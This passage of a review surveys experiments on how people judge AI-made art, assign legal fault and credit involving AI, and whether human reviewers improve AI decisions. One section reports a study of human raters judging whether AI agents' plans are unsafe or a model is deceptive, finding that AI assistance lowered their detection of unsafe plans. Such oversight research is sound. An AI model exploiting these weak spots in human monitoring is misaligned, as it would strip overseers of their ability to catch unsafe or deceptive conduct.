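| Threat to human uniqueness | AI seems crude, or the viewer doesn't think that creativity belongs to humans |
| Less effort | The AI, or the person using it, worked long and hard |
| Expected lower quality | The viewer knows that AI does this task well |
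| Dislike of AI companies | A university or an artists' cooperative built the model |
| Wanting contact with a person | The work is useful rather than expressive, such as a list of ideas |

As AI improves, the threat explanation predicts a growing penalty, while the quality explanation predicts a shrinking one. *Descriptive Statistics* found that the penalty fell over time. It also found that the penalty was large when a study described the AI as worse than the human (−0.53), smaller when it described them as equal (−0.23), and too small to distinguish from zero when it described the AI as better (−0.11). Both results favour the quality explanation, but if expected quality alone explained the penalty, there should have been none when the two were described as equal. Most of these studies also concerned tasks with a measurable result, whereas there is no agreed measure of how well someone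 paints.

Zhang and colleagues tested how effort affects ratings, using an invented program called SuperPainter. Sixty people read that its developer had spent four years and 500 million yuan on it, and that it took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. They rated its pictures as more creative, beautiful and delicate than those of an ordinary AI, but didn't like them any better, and they still rated human work highest. Effort seems to remove some of the difference between ratings of AI and human work. But participants may have been responding to the quality they expected from such a large investment.

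In three of the writing experiments, the penalty disappeared or even reversed once the researchers statistically controlled for how much effort readers thought had gone into the text. This isn't decisive evidence that perceived effort explains the penalty, because each reader rated both the text and the effort at about the same time. A reader who already dislikes a story may say that little work went into it.

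There is hardly any direct evidence on whether dislike of AI companies contributes to the bias. The writing experiments first named ChatGPT and later switched to "an advanced AI model". The penalty for the AI label persisted, so it doesn't depend on one brand, though readers may still have had the industry in mind. Results on general attitudes to AI are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' first study, with 60 people, those who were more favourable to AI showed less bias. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found the bias whatever participants felt about AI, including in a representative US sample of 709 people. None of these experiments varied who owned the model or whether its makers had paid the artists whose work it was trained on, which would be the obvious test.

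The idea that people want contact with a person has better support. Zhang and colleagues asked 102 people to rate the novelty and usefulness of 60 suggested uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in a clear, waterproof resin. Telling some of them that AI had come up with half of the ideas made no significant difference to the ratings. Viewers may want a person behind a painting but not care who thought of a use for resin. In a study this small, however, the result is only weak to moderate evidence that the label has no effect, and the researchers had switched from pictures to text as well as from art to science.

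Raj and colleagues also found that the AI label made a text seem less authentic in every writing experiment that measured authenticity. This statistically accounted for the lower ratings, and was consistently a better explanation than threat. But calling a text inauthentic may be little more than another way of saying that a machine wrote it and the reader doesn't like it, in which case it describes the reaction more than it explains it.

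The contact explanation does not easily explain the collaboration results. If readers wanted a person behind the story, a writer who had used AI as a tool should have satisfied them at least partly, but she didn't, even when a person had written every word. Perhaps readers felt they could no longer tell which sentences were hers. An experiment could test this by telling readers exactly what the software had done, for instance that it had corrected the spelling.

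The evidence supports effort, expected quality and a wish for human contact as explanations for the ratings better than it supports threatened uniqueness. None of the four has passed a fully clean test, and each can be true of different readers. The threat explanation has the most direct evidence against it, since researchers in three experiments measured a sense of threatened identity and found that it didn't explain the ratings.

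### Looking better next to a machine

*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also reports experiments in which participants rated two paintings in turn. In the groups compared here, the second painting was the same and always had a human label, while the first had either a human or an AI label. In three experiments with 405, 789 and 709 participants, people thought more highly of the second painting when they believed AI had made the first. In the last two, participants rated the second painting's creativity directly, and those ratings were also higher after a painting they believed was made by AI.

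This could be a defensive reaction, with people rallying to the human artist after seeing what a machine can do. If so, people anxious about AI should have raised their ratings most. Their ratings did rise slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Contrast is a simpler explanation, since the human artist's work may seem better by comparison whatever the viewer thinks of AI.

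The last experiment measured how much extra credit an artist gets for a collaboration when viewers have just seen art by AI alone. All 527 participants saw a painting that an artist had supposedly made with an AI program, and estimated how much of the effort was human. Those who had first seen a painting by AI alone credited the artist with 54% of the effort, compared with 37% among those who had first seen a painting by a human alone.

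On average, participants rated the collaboration below human work and above AI work. In the writing experiments, by contrast, a person's help made no difference. Participants saw the pictures one after another, which invites people to place a mixed case in the middle, whereas each reader judged a single story. The description also presented the artist and the program as partners, while the readers learned only that someone had used an AI model.

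An artist who works with AI would benefit from exhibiting beside pictures that AI made alone. The effect could also influence a prize judge who reads ten wholly generated entries and then one that a person has edited. The judge may give the editor more credit than she would have after ten entirely human entries, though the editor did the same work. Avery and Schuster's copyright experiment asked people about the ownership of such works, and a generous estimate of the human share could be worth money there.

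## Experiments and surveys on legal judgments

A juror in a copyright trial who marks down a picture because of its label can cost a company thousands of dollars. Avery and Schuster (2025), in *AI Artists on the Stand*, tested whether jurors might do this by asking 397 American residents, recruited online, to judge a lawsuit.

Participants read about Jessica Cassatt, an invented up-and-coming painter. A large company wants advertising pictures "in the style of Jessica Cassatt". Half the participants read that it hired a freelance designer, and the other half read that it used an AI art generator. In both versions, the designer or the AI produces ten pictures that build on a broad knowledge of art, including Cassatt's paintings, and the company prints one of the ten in its advertisements. Cassatt thinks the company has ripped her off, and she sues. Participants judged whether the company had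 infringed her copyright, but were not asked who owned the company's picture.

Participants could look at both pictures while they answered. For half of them, the researchers swapped the two, presenting Cassatt's picture as the company's, and some people saw a different pair. Participants read a short version of the instructions a jury would get. The company infringes only if the pictures are "substantially similar", and a shared style doesn't count, because copyright doesn't protect style. Participants then rated three statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

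| Statement | Average if a designer made it | Average if AI made it | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two pictures are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | 0.39 |
| If I were the artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 | 0.43 |
| If I were on the jury, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 | 0.41 |

Each gap is modest, about 0.4 of the typical spread in people's answers, because people disagreed widely whichever version they read. Their answers varied about as much as if they had been spread evenly over all seven options. A statistical model that combined the label with age, gender, race and familiarity with art and AI accounted for only about 7% of the variation.

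The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the designer group leaned against infringement on average and the AI group leaned very slightly towards it. The label could therefore matter in a close case, but it probably wouldn't change the outcome of a very weak one.

Participants also chose a remedy, scored from 1 for no punishment through 2 for an order to stop and 3 for damages to 4 for both. The AI group averaged 2.51 and the designer group 2.13. When they set damages between $0 and $30,000, the AI group awarded $7,719 on average, 30% more than the designer group's $5,931. If the label had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, so the difference just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also slightly more inclined to call the infringement willful, which can raise the damages in a real case.

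The researchers ran this experiment in July 2023 and repeated it that October with 204 new participants. A colleague had suggested that people might object to AI mainly when a large company uses it, so the researchers made the advertiser a small business. The effects were about as big as before, at 0.36 for similarity, 0.45 for suing and 0.43 for infringement. Dislike of large companies therefore doesn't explain the result. However, this time both groups on average leaned towards finding no infringement, and the AI label only made people less sure that there was none.

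### What the label changed

The AI group thought the company's picture had taken much less effort, was less beautiful and creative, and was less ethical to make and less fair to use in the campaign. But when the researchers asked how much the two pictures looked alike, the groups differed by only 0.29 points, a gap that wasn't statistically reliable. The effect size was about 0.19, half that of the effect on the legal question of substantial similarity. The two groups seem to have seen nearly the same resemblance but drawn different legal conclusions from it.

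Motivated reasoning would explain this. In an earlier experiment that Avery and Schuster describe, the law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh and colleagues told participants that an artist had spent either two months or ten minutes on a picture that someone else then copied. American copyright law protects the picture equally in either case, but participants were more likely to call the copy substantially similar when the original had taken two months. Balganesh's team thought that participants found it unfair to copy hard work, wanted to punish the copier, and so reached the finding that allowed it. The participants overvalued human labour by the law's standard, but the artist was human in both versions, so the experiment did not test how people judge machine outputs.

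Avery and Schuster regard the identity of the maker as legally irrelevant. That is clearly right for similarity, since participants could see both pictures, but slightly less clear for infringement, because American law also requires that the second maker copied the first. A participant might reasonably suspect that software trained on Cassatt's paintings copies them more directly than a designer who has merely seen them, even though the story described their knowledge in the same words. The researchers claim that the bias exists, though not that it is unjust, and that it could discourage companies from making new works with AI, when copyright is meant to encourage new works.

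### From punishing AI to crediting people

The trial experiment measured how much more harshly participants treated AI, but it didn't test whether they give extra credit for a human contribution, because they judged either a designer's work or a machine's, never a mixture. If the company had paid the designer to spend ten minutes retouching an AI picture, participants might have been as lenient as they were with the designer alone, which would be strong evidence that they overvalue human involvement. Or they might have been as harsh as they were with AI alone, giving the designer's work no credit, as happened with a writer's work in the experiments on short stories. The experiment also had no group that saw the picture without a label, so part of the gap may be leniency towards designers.

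Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025), in *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, came closer to the question of credit by asking 235 students about Alex, a digital artist who makes a second picture by hand from a first. Half the students read that Alex had drawn the first picture himself, and half that he had generated it by prompting an AI system. Each student saw versions of the second picture that were unchanged, slightly changed in colour or contrast, or dramatically reworked, and rated from 1 to 5 how transformative it was, how far its essence had changed, and how much creativity had gone into making it.

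The ratings depended almost entirely on how much the picture had been reworked. Unchanged pictures averaged 1.12 for creativity, slightly changed ones 1.82 and dramatically reworked ones 3.49. Across all three versions, pictures that started from Alex's own drawing averaged 2.20 for creativity and those that started from AI averaged 2.08. That difference was not reliable for any one of the three versions, and the source did not reliably affect the other two ratings.

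In a second study, 119 other students also read how long Alex had spent on the first picture: less than an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours. Spending more time on the first picture did not raise the second picture's creativity rating, which was 2.19 when the first had taken under an hour and 2.10 when it had taken a hundred hours. Kamper and colleagues suggest that people associate creativity with spontaneity.

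This result is evidence against the idea that people automatically reward human involvement, or that any trace of AI spoils a work for them. But the study's design made this result more likely. Every student saw all three amounts of reworking side by side, which made the differences obvious, while the AI label appeared in the introduction and described a picture that the questions weren't about. The students rated how much Alex had added to the source, which they could reasonably do without considering where the source came from. The questions did not cover whether Alex should own the copyright.

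Kamper and colleagues conclude that the US Copyright Office treats AI as an "original sin" that no later human work can remedy. This conclusion overstates how much the students and the officials disagree. The examiner in Jason Allen's case, which inspired the study, was willing to consider his Photoshop changes on their own. Officials who register a person's changes and leave out the generated source do roughly what the students did.

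### Who deserves the copyright?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, asked directly about authorship and rights. They ran an online art contest with 432 Americans. Some made a picture with the image generator DALL-E 3 and judged it, others did the same and then judged other people's pictures too, and the rest only judged. The makers of the ten best-rated pictures each won $25 and had their work shown on a website.

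The makers did little work for their rights. Half of them generated at most two pictures, and the average maker took just under six minutes. Participants still tended to agree weakly that making the pictures had taken creativity and effort, but they were neutral about whether it had taken skill.

| Possible author | Average agreement that it is an author (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|
| The artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 |
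| The person who used the model | 0.51 |
| The model itself | 0.03 |
| The company that developed the model | −0.48 |

Participants could name more than one rights-holder. More than 60% said the user should have the right to display and copy the picture, and about half said the same of the artists whose work trained the model. Only about a third wanted the company to have commercial rights, and about a fifth chose the model.

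American officials would refuse copyright to somebody who typed two prompts, so these participants were more generous than the law. The study didn't ask them what they thought copyright was for, so we can't tell whether they overvalued the user's part. They ranked the company below the software, even though people at the company had built the system that made the pictures, so their ranking isn't simply a preference for humans over machines. They may have been siding with individuals against corporations.

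When they could win $25, makers rated their own pictures about 1.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than rival contestants rated them, and about 2 points higher than people who had made nothing. Taking part therefore affected judgement, as one would expect with a prize at stake.

But the makers rated themselves 0.85 points lower as authors on the seven-point scale than rival contestants rated them. People who judged both their own and others' pictures also rated the others higher as authors. Lima and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that users may know that authorship can bring liability as well as money. Or a maker may remember typing one sentence and being surprised by the result, while others assume that she planned it. If so, judges who rely on the finished work may overestimate the human contribution more than the maker does.

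### Blaming the person who takes over

The fear of liability has some basis. Avery ran an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2021), on whom ordinary Americans blame when software hands control to a person and something then goes wrong.

In the first experiment, 30 people read about sixteen accidents involving a car that mostly drives itself. In each, the software told the driver to take over, either shortly or some time before the crash. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), where 50 meant an equal share, and the average was 12.5. When new groups of 30 could blame the software's developers or the company instead, the averages were 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. Asking a further group of 35 about fault, blame, legal liability or "proximate cause", the term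 American courts use for a cause close enough to the harm to make someone liable, made no reliable difference.

Avery calls this "fumble bias", because the person fumbles a pass that she was badly placed to catch. People who have been watching a machine for an hour pay less attention, trust it too much and lose practice. They also need time to understand what is happening on the road. But the car experiment can't prove that the blame was excessive. In some of the stories the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so a participant could fairly blame her for it. The experiment also has no version in which one person hands control to another.

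The second experiment adds a comparison between AI and human recommendations. The 130 participants read about a court where judges receive bail recommendations and remain responsible for every decision. A young Black man is charged with assault, and the recommended bail is $40,000, although about $5,000 would be more usual. The judge sets bail at $40,000. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the court dismisses the charges. Auditors later suspect racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI system, and half that it came from a human expert with an equally good record.

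When the adviser was a human expert, participants split the fault almost evenly, with an average of 46.8 on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). When the adviser was an AI, the average was 37.6, which puts more of the fault on the judge. The effect size is 0.41, about the same as in the copyright trial. Only this comparison supports the word "bias", because in both versions the rules made the judge responsible and he did the same thing. It had 65 people in each group, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

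Avery explains this as people shifting blame towards whoever seems capable of acting morally. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more blame to those they rated higher. In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research showing how badly a handover from a machine disadvantages the person taking over. This half split the blame evenly, at 49.4, compared with 38.3 in the other half. Because the information stated plainly that handovers set people up to fail, some participants may have just followed the hint. Still, a judge could give a jury similar information.

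Overblaming a person and overvaluing her can both come from treating her part as larger than it was. Suppose a reviewer has time to check one file in ten, and the software makes a mistake in one of the other nine. A jury that puts most of the fault on her assumes she had real influence over that file. A court that accepts her signature as meaningful human involvement makes the same assumption, and so does a prize committee that credits her with a discovery she only approved. If fault is meant to make people who could have prevented harm pay for it, the jury has given her involvement too much weight.

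However, fumble bias fits the uniqueness hypothesis badly. People who wanted to defend humanity's standing against machines would be expected to blame the machine whenever they could. Avery's participants seem to have believed in a kind of human uniqueness, that only people can be fully responsible, but they showed no sign of feeling threatened, and the belief led them to blame the humans in the story more.

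### Human and machine judges

Many people say a machine shouldn't judge them because they want their day in court. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this in two experiments on procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a judge reaches a decision rather than of who wins. They see the question as practically important because earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are just, so a court that seems unfair might weaken obedience even if its rulings were correct.

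Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that participants saw human judges as fairer than AI judges when everything else was equal. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. The human advantage was related more to how accurate and thorough people expected the decision to be than to softer qualities. They report in their summary that in some circumstances people saw a robot court as no less fair than a human one.

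This matters for the argument from dignity. If a claimant wants a human judge because a human will listen, a machine that listens can meet part of her wish, at least in the eyes of the public. The gap would have remained if people had insisted on a human whatever the machine did. But the experiments measure how fair a court seems, and a machine could seem to listen without taking what she says into account. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' objection to machines that only appear human would fully apply to such a court.

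"Fair" can mean several things, and researchers often measure it crudely. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) includes a survey of 394 Americans about automated government decisions, which measured procedural fairness with one question on a five-point scale. Someone who answers "unfair" might mean that the software makes mistakes, that it gives her no chance to explain herself, or that she dislikes the government.

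Expectations about how machines decide may explain part of the gap. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked 2,664 Americans in six experiments to predict the verdicts of a human judge and a computer judge. In the first four, the Blue Bus Company is on trial because a bus killed a woman's dog. The evidence consists of a witness who identifies buses correctly 85% of the time and a statistic that the company runs 85% of the buses in the area.

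Participants expected the computer to convict more readily than a human judge. In one experiment, they rated the computer's likelihood of convicting at 5.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a human judge's at 4.61. People who imagined being the judge gave 4.36. In another experiment, a taxi company had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital. Participants expected the computer to both punish and reward more readily, but the difference was larger for punishment.

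In the last two experiments, participants also expected a human judge to give more weight to a witness than to a statistic about buses in general, and a computer to treat the two alike. The first four experiments did not show this difference, and the sixth suggests that their cartoon pictures had hidden it. The fear that software will convict someone because of what similar people have done, like Eric Loomis's complaint about his risk score, is therefore a belief about how machines reason rather than a dislike of machines, and evidence could change it. But English and colleagues asked participants only for predictions, so their results don't show how any real system weighs a witness.

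### Judges in the experiment

Almost all of these participants were members of the public or students. The exception among legal experiments on machines is *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022), which tested 967 sitting American trial judges from state and federal courts.

Each judge read about a road accident in which either a person was driving or the car was driving itself. The two versions were otherwise the same. Some judges assigned fault, and they gave more of it to the self-driving car than to the human driver. Others set compensation for an injury, and they awarded more when a self-driving car had caused it, although the injury and the defendant were the same.

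The result on compensation is more troubling. A judge could defend a stricter standard of fault for new technology, for instance because a manufacturer can correct every car at once. But compensation is supposed to repay the victim for the harm, and an injury is just as bad whoever was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich found in earlier work, with the law professor Chris Guthrie, that judges rely on much the same mental shortcuts as everyone else. Their self-driving experiments suggest that legal training doesn't remove a bias against machines either. However, a chapter in *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives* (2024) proposes, without testing the idea, that expert decision-makers might reduce some of the problems that arise when the law deals with people and robots together.

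The judges' results are compatible with those of Avery's participants, because the questions differed. Each judge saw one accident with one kind of driver, and the judges were stricter when the driver was a machine. Avery's participants divided the fault for a single accident between a machine and the person who had taken over from it, and they assigned most of it to the person. If both patterns hold in court, a manufacturer would face more liability for a car that drives itself all the way into a crash than for one that hands over to its owner just before. This would give manufacturers a reason unrelated to safety to keep a human in the loop.

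In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge scenarios with either a human or a machine in the leading role, and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. For example, people make some allowance for a driver who injures someone despite meaning well, but they judge a self-driving car only by the injury because it has no intentions to consider.

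Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments are about accidents, and don't test whether judges give a person too much credit for a picture or an invention. The evidence on that is anecdotal. Avery and Schuster mention a 1970 case in which a federal appeals court found that one greeting card company had infringed another's cards, and remarked that the defendant employed no writers or artists of its own. Pamela Samuelson, one of the law professors who wanted detailed prompts to count as authorship, thinks the court was probably influenced by a sense that the company hadn't done enough creative work itself. If so, real judges did what Balganesh's participants did.

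### What lay samples can stand in for

How far the other experiments apply to the law depends on who makes the decision in question.

| Decision | Who makes it in the United States | What a lay sample can show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture infringes a copyright, and the damages | Often a jury | A good deal about jurors' first reactions |
| Who was at fault in an accident | Often a jury | The same |
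| Whether someone can register a picture made with AI | An examiner, whom a judge can overrule | Very little |
| Who invented a molecule | The applicant, an examiner, and a court if somebody objects | Very little, unless a jury hears the case |
| Whether a law should require a human reviewer | Legislators | What voters might accept |

Even for juries, a survey of laypeople shows only where jurors might start. Real jurors hear days of evidence, listen to lawyers challenge each other's arguments, and then have to agree on a verdict, which in federal civil cases must normally be unanimous. In the copyright experiment, participants read about a page and answered alone. Deliberation could weaken the effect of the label if a juror points out that the pictures are the same whoever made them, or strengthen it if most jurors already dislike AI. Lawyers can also use the bias. Avery and Schuster expect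 them to bring more lawsuits against companies that use AI, and to press for settlements, because they know how a jury may react.

Unlike the study participants, judges have to give reasons that another court can check, and examiners apply written guidance to file after file. These routines may protect them from a passing reaction to the word "AI". They may also make the reaction habitual, since an examiner who has learned that AI means a problem will look harder for one. Neither the average from 397 people online nor Kamper and colleagues' studies of students can show which effect occurs, and Kamper and colleagues call for tests with artists and legal experts.

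Copyright and patent examiners decide more of these cases than judges do, but none of the samples include them. Testing them would be fairly easy. Two groups of copyright examiners would receive the same application from an illustrator who has repainted part of a picture she didn't make. One group would read that the original was a photograph whose copyright has expired, and the other that it was an AI image. In both cases she excludes the original from her claim, so the legal question is the same and the two groups should register her changes equally often. If the AI group refused more often, the label would have affected a decision where it has no legal role. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as big as the one on Avery and Schuster's jurors, the researchers would need about 100 examiners in each group, or about 400 in each for an effect half that size.

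## Experiments and audits on what human reviewers add

Most rules that require a human reviewer assume the reviewer will catch some of the software's mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers cases with known answers and counting the mistakes that remain after review.

### When review reduces mistakes

A reviewer can repair a wrong decision, but she can also spoil a right one. Call the software's error rate e, the share of its errors that she catches c, and the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses r. Out of all decisions, she repairs c·e and spoils r·(1−e), so review reduces errors only when

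c·e > r·(1−e)

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but also reverses 60 of the 900 correct decisions, 120 claimants end up with a wrong decision, 20 more than without her review. If she wrongly reverses only 30, the total falls to 90. For yes-or-no decisions like these, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her reversals are right.

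As software improves, it gets harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than she introduces. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and she catches 40% of them, she breaks even if she spoils 40 of the 900 correct decisions, or 4.4%. If a new version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 and she still catches 40% of them, she corrects eight. She then breaks even if she spoils eight of the 980 correct decisions, or 0.8%, and staying below that rate is hard for someone who reads files all day.

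### Advice before or after a judgment

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people catch more errors if they make up their own minds before seeing a machine's advice. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish adults each judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements that together pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

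One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group judged first and saw the rating afterwards. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the group that judged first were correct, compared with 37% of the group that saw the rating first.

But judging correctly at first did little to protect people from a wrong rating. When those who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% ended up with the right answer, not reliably more than the 34% in the other group. Of the 150 people in both groups, only 25 accepted the wrong rating and 58 corrected it. The other 67 noticed that something was off but didn't fix it, settling on a "medium" probability of guilt.

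In the second experiment, 260 participants each rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating gave an average of 28, compared with 18 among those who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 71 for those who had seen the rating and 80 for those who hadn't. The wrong advice therefore moved ratings by about ten points but didn't reverse most people's judgments. Once both groups had seen the advice, about 30% of each group corrected it in all three cases where it was wrong.

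The participants were laypeople judging invented cases, but their task was easier than a real reviewer's because the evidence was short, one-sided and on the screen. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion to flag possible errors and a third party settling disagreements. Their results support the first step better than the second, since a wrong second opinion made people who had been right less accurate. The arrangement also loses most of the time that software saves, because somebody has to work through every file.

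### A hundred experiments, up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They report the differences as Hedges' g, which is interpreted much like Cohen's d. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

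The relevant comparison depends on the decision. If a hospital's doctors will make the diagnosis in any case, the comparison between doctors with and without software shows that good software will probably help them. A legislator deciding whether to add a compulsory reviewer to a working system needs to compare the combination with the system alone.

The result of that comparison depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, with the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and equally accurate AI.

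| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesise that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review, for example, would also be unable to tell when the AI has misjudged one.

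In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement lawmakers usually ask for. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference. Human-AI combinations did worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) than on open-ended creative tasks (g = 0.19), though the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Nearly all the AI systems were also much weaker than current ones.

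### Newer models

Stronger models haven't solved the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little from using a model that outscored them.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both sides of the break-even condition. They had 416 paid online raters answer 3,957 questions that come up in supervising AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each question. Some raters worked unaided. Others saw three likely answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, or worked through the question in steps that Google's Gemini had mostly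 filled in.

The table gives shares of all questions. The figures for assisted raters are approximate and follow from the published accuracy rates.

| Whose answer replaces the AI's | AI errors repaired | Correct AI answers spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters, replacing Sonnet's | 12.7% | 15.5% | −2.8 points |
| Raters helped by Sonnet, replacing Sonnet's | 7% | 11% | −4 points |
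| Unaided raters, replacing Gemini's | 13.2% | 14.2% | −1.0 point |
| Raters helped by Gemini, replacing Gemini's | 8% | 7% | +1 point |

Only the raters with Gemini's help passed the test, and only narrowly. They passed by agreeing with the model more often when it was right, not by catching more of its errors. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, unaided raters answered correctly 36% of the time, and raters with its help only 22%. Sonnet's help had a similar effect, reducing the share from 37% to 21%. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, unaided raters spotted the danger 90% of the time, compared with 81% for raters with Sonnet's help and 85% for those with Gemini's. This is a bad result for oversight, because the overseer's job is to catch unsafe plans.

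The raters weren't experts, and an office that trained its reviewers might do better. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so people had more room to help than on tasks that AI does well. The human answers contained useful information, since someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 variations on rules for choosing between the two sources, the best rules averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better source.

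An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found even less to gain. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's help improved people's answers to the questions it was least sure of, but mostly when its suggestions were correct.

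Part of the trouble may be that reviewers count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's. If she weighed all the evidence perfectly, the two together would never do worse than either alone. But when her evidence overlaps the AI's and she treats its agreement as independent confirmation, she becomes overconfident. In the model, giving her a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. In real data on workers paired with GPT-4o, the AI alone did better than the team.

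Two recent studies had better results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed requests from companies that buy unpaid debts. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the company can ask the court to rule in its favour by default, and someone has to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. For half of the reviews, the students used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the passage it relied on, with a link to the page.

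On average across the requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took about a quarter less time. They were also one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference could be due to chance. They followed some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The quotations probably helped, because checking whether a date appears on page 12 is much easier than finding it among 55 pages.

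The other success is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people answered questions in teams with AI systems. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team and just over a third for people alone. People gave an answer that neither of their AI partners had proposed only 7.7% of the time. They mostly helped by choosing well between the two AIs' answers, a choice that a reviewer who sees only one recommendation doesn't have.

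### Judges who overrode the score

Reviewers in laboratory experiments have little at stake, so the best evidence on professionals making real decisions comes from American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a working paper that a leading economics journal accepted in 2025, studies a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to early 2020. Bail judges there saw a score for each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, with a recommendation to release or detain. They could override the recommendation and often did. The law let them consider only the same two risks, so the software was built for the same goal the judges had.

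Comparing judges with the software is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of her defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the software had chosen which 70% to release. This distinguishes a judge who is more lenient than the software from one who is worse at predicting.

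The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The 10% of judges who beat the software did so on both accuracy and fairness.

The good judges and the other judges used the information in the software's report in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the software didn't have. In a survey, the good judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also became harsher with low-risk defendants after a different defendant, already out on bail, was arrested for a serious violent crime.

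These results support the old argument that a person can see what the software misses, but only for one judge in ten. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges were similar to the rest in age, politics and experience, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court could hardly identify them from their CVs, but it could track each judge's overrides and give more freedom to those whose overrides turn out well. The software was a simple points system, and a more accurate one would be harder to beat.

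A reviewer may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The economist Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. If so, warning judges about automation bias wouldn't change much.

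### What British employers thought they were doing

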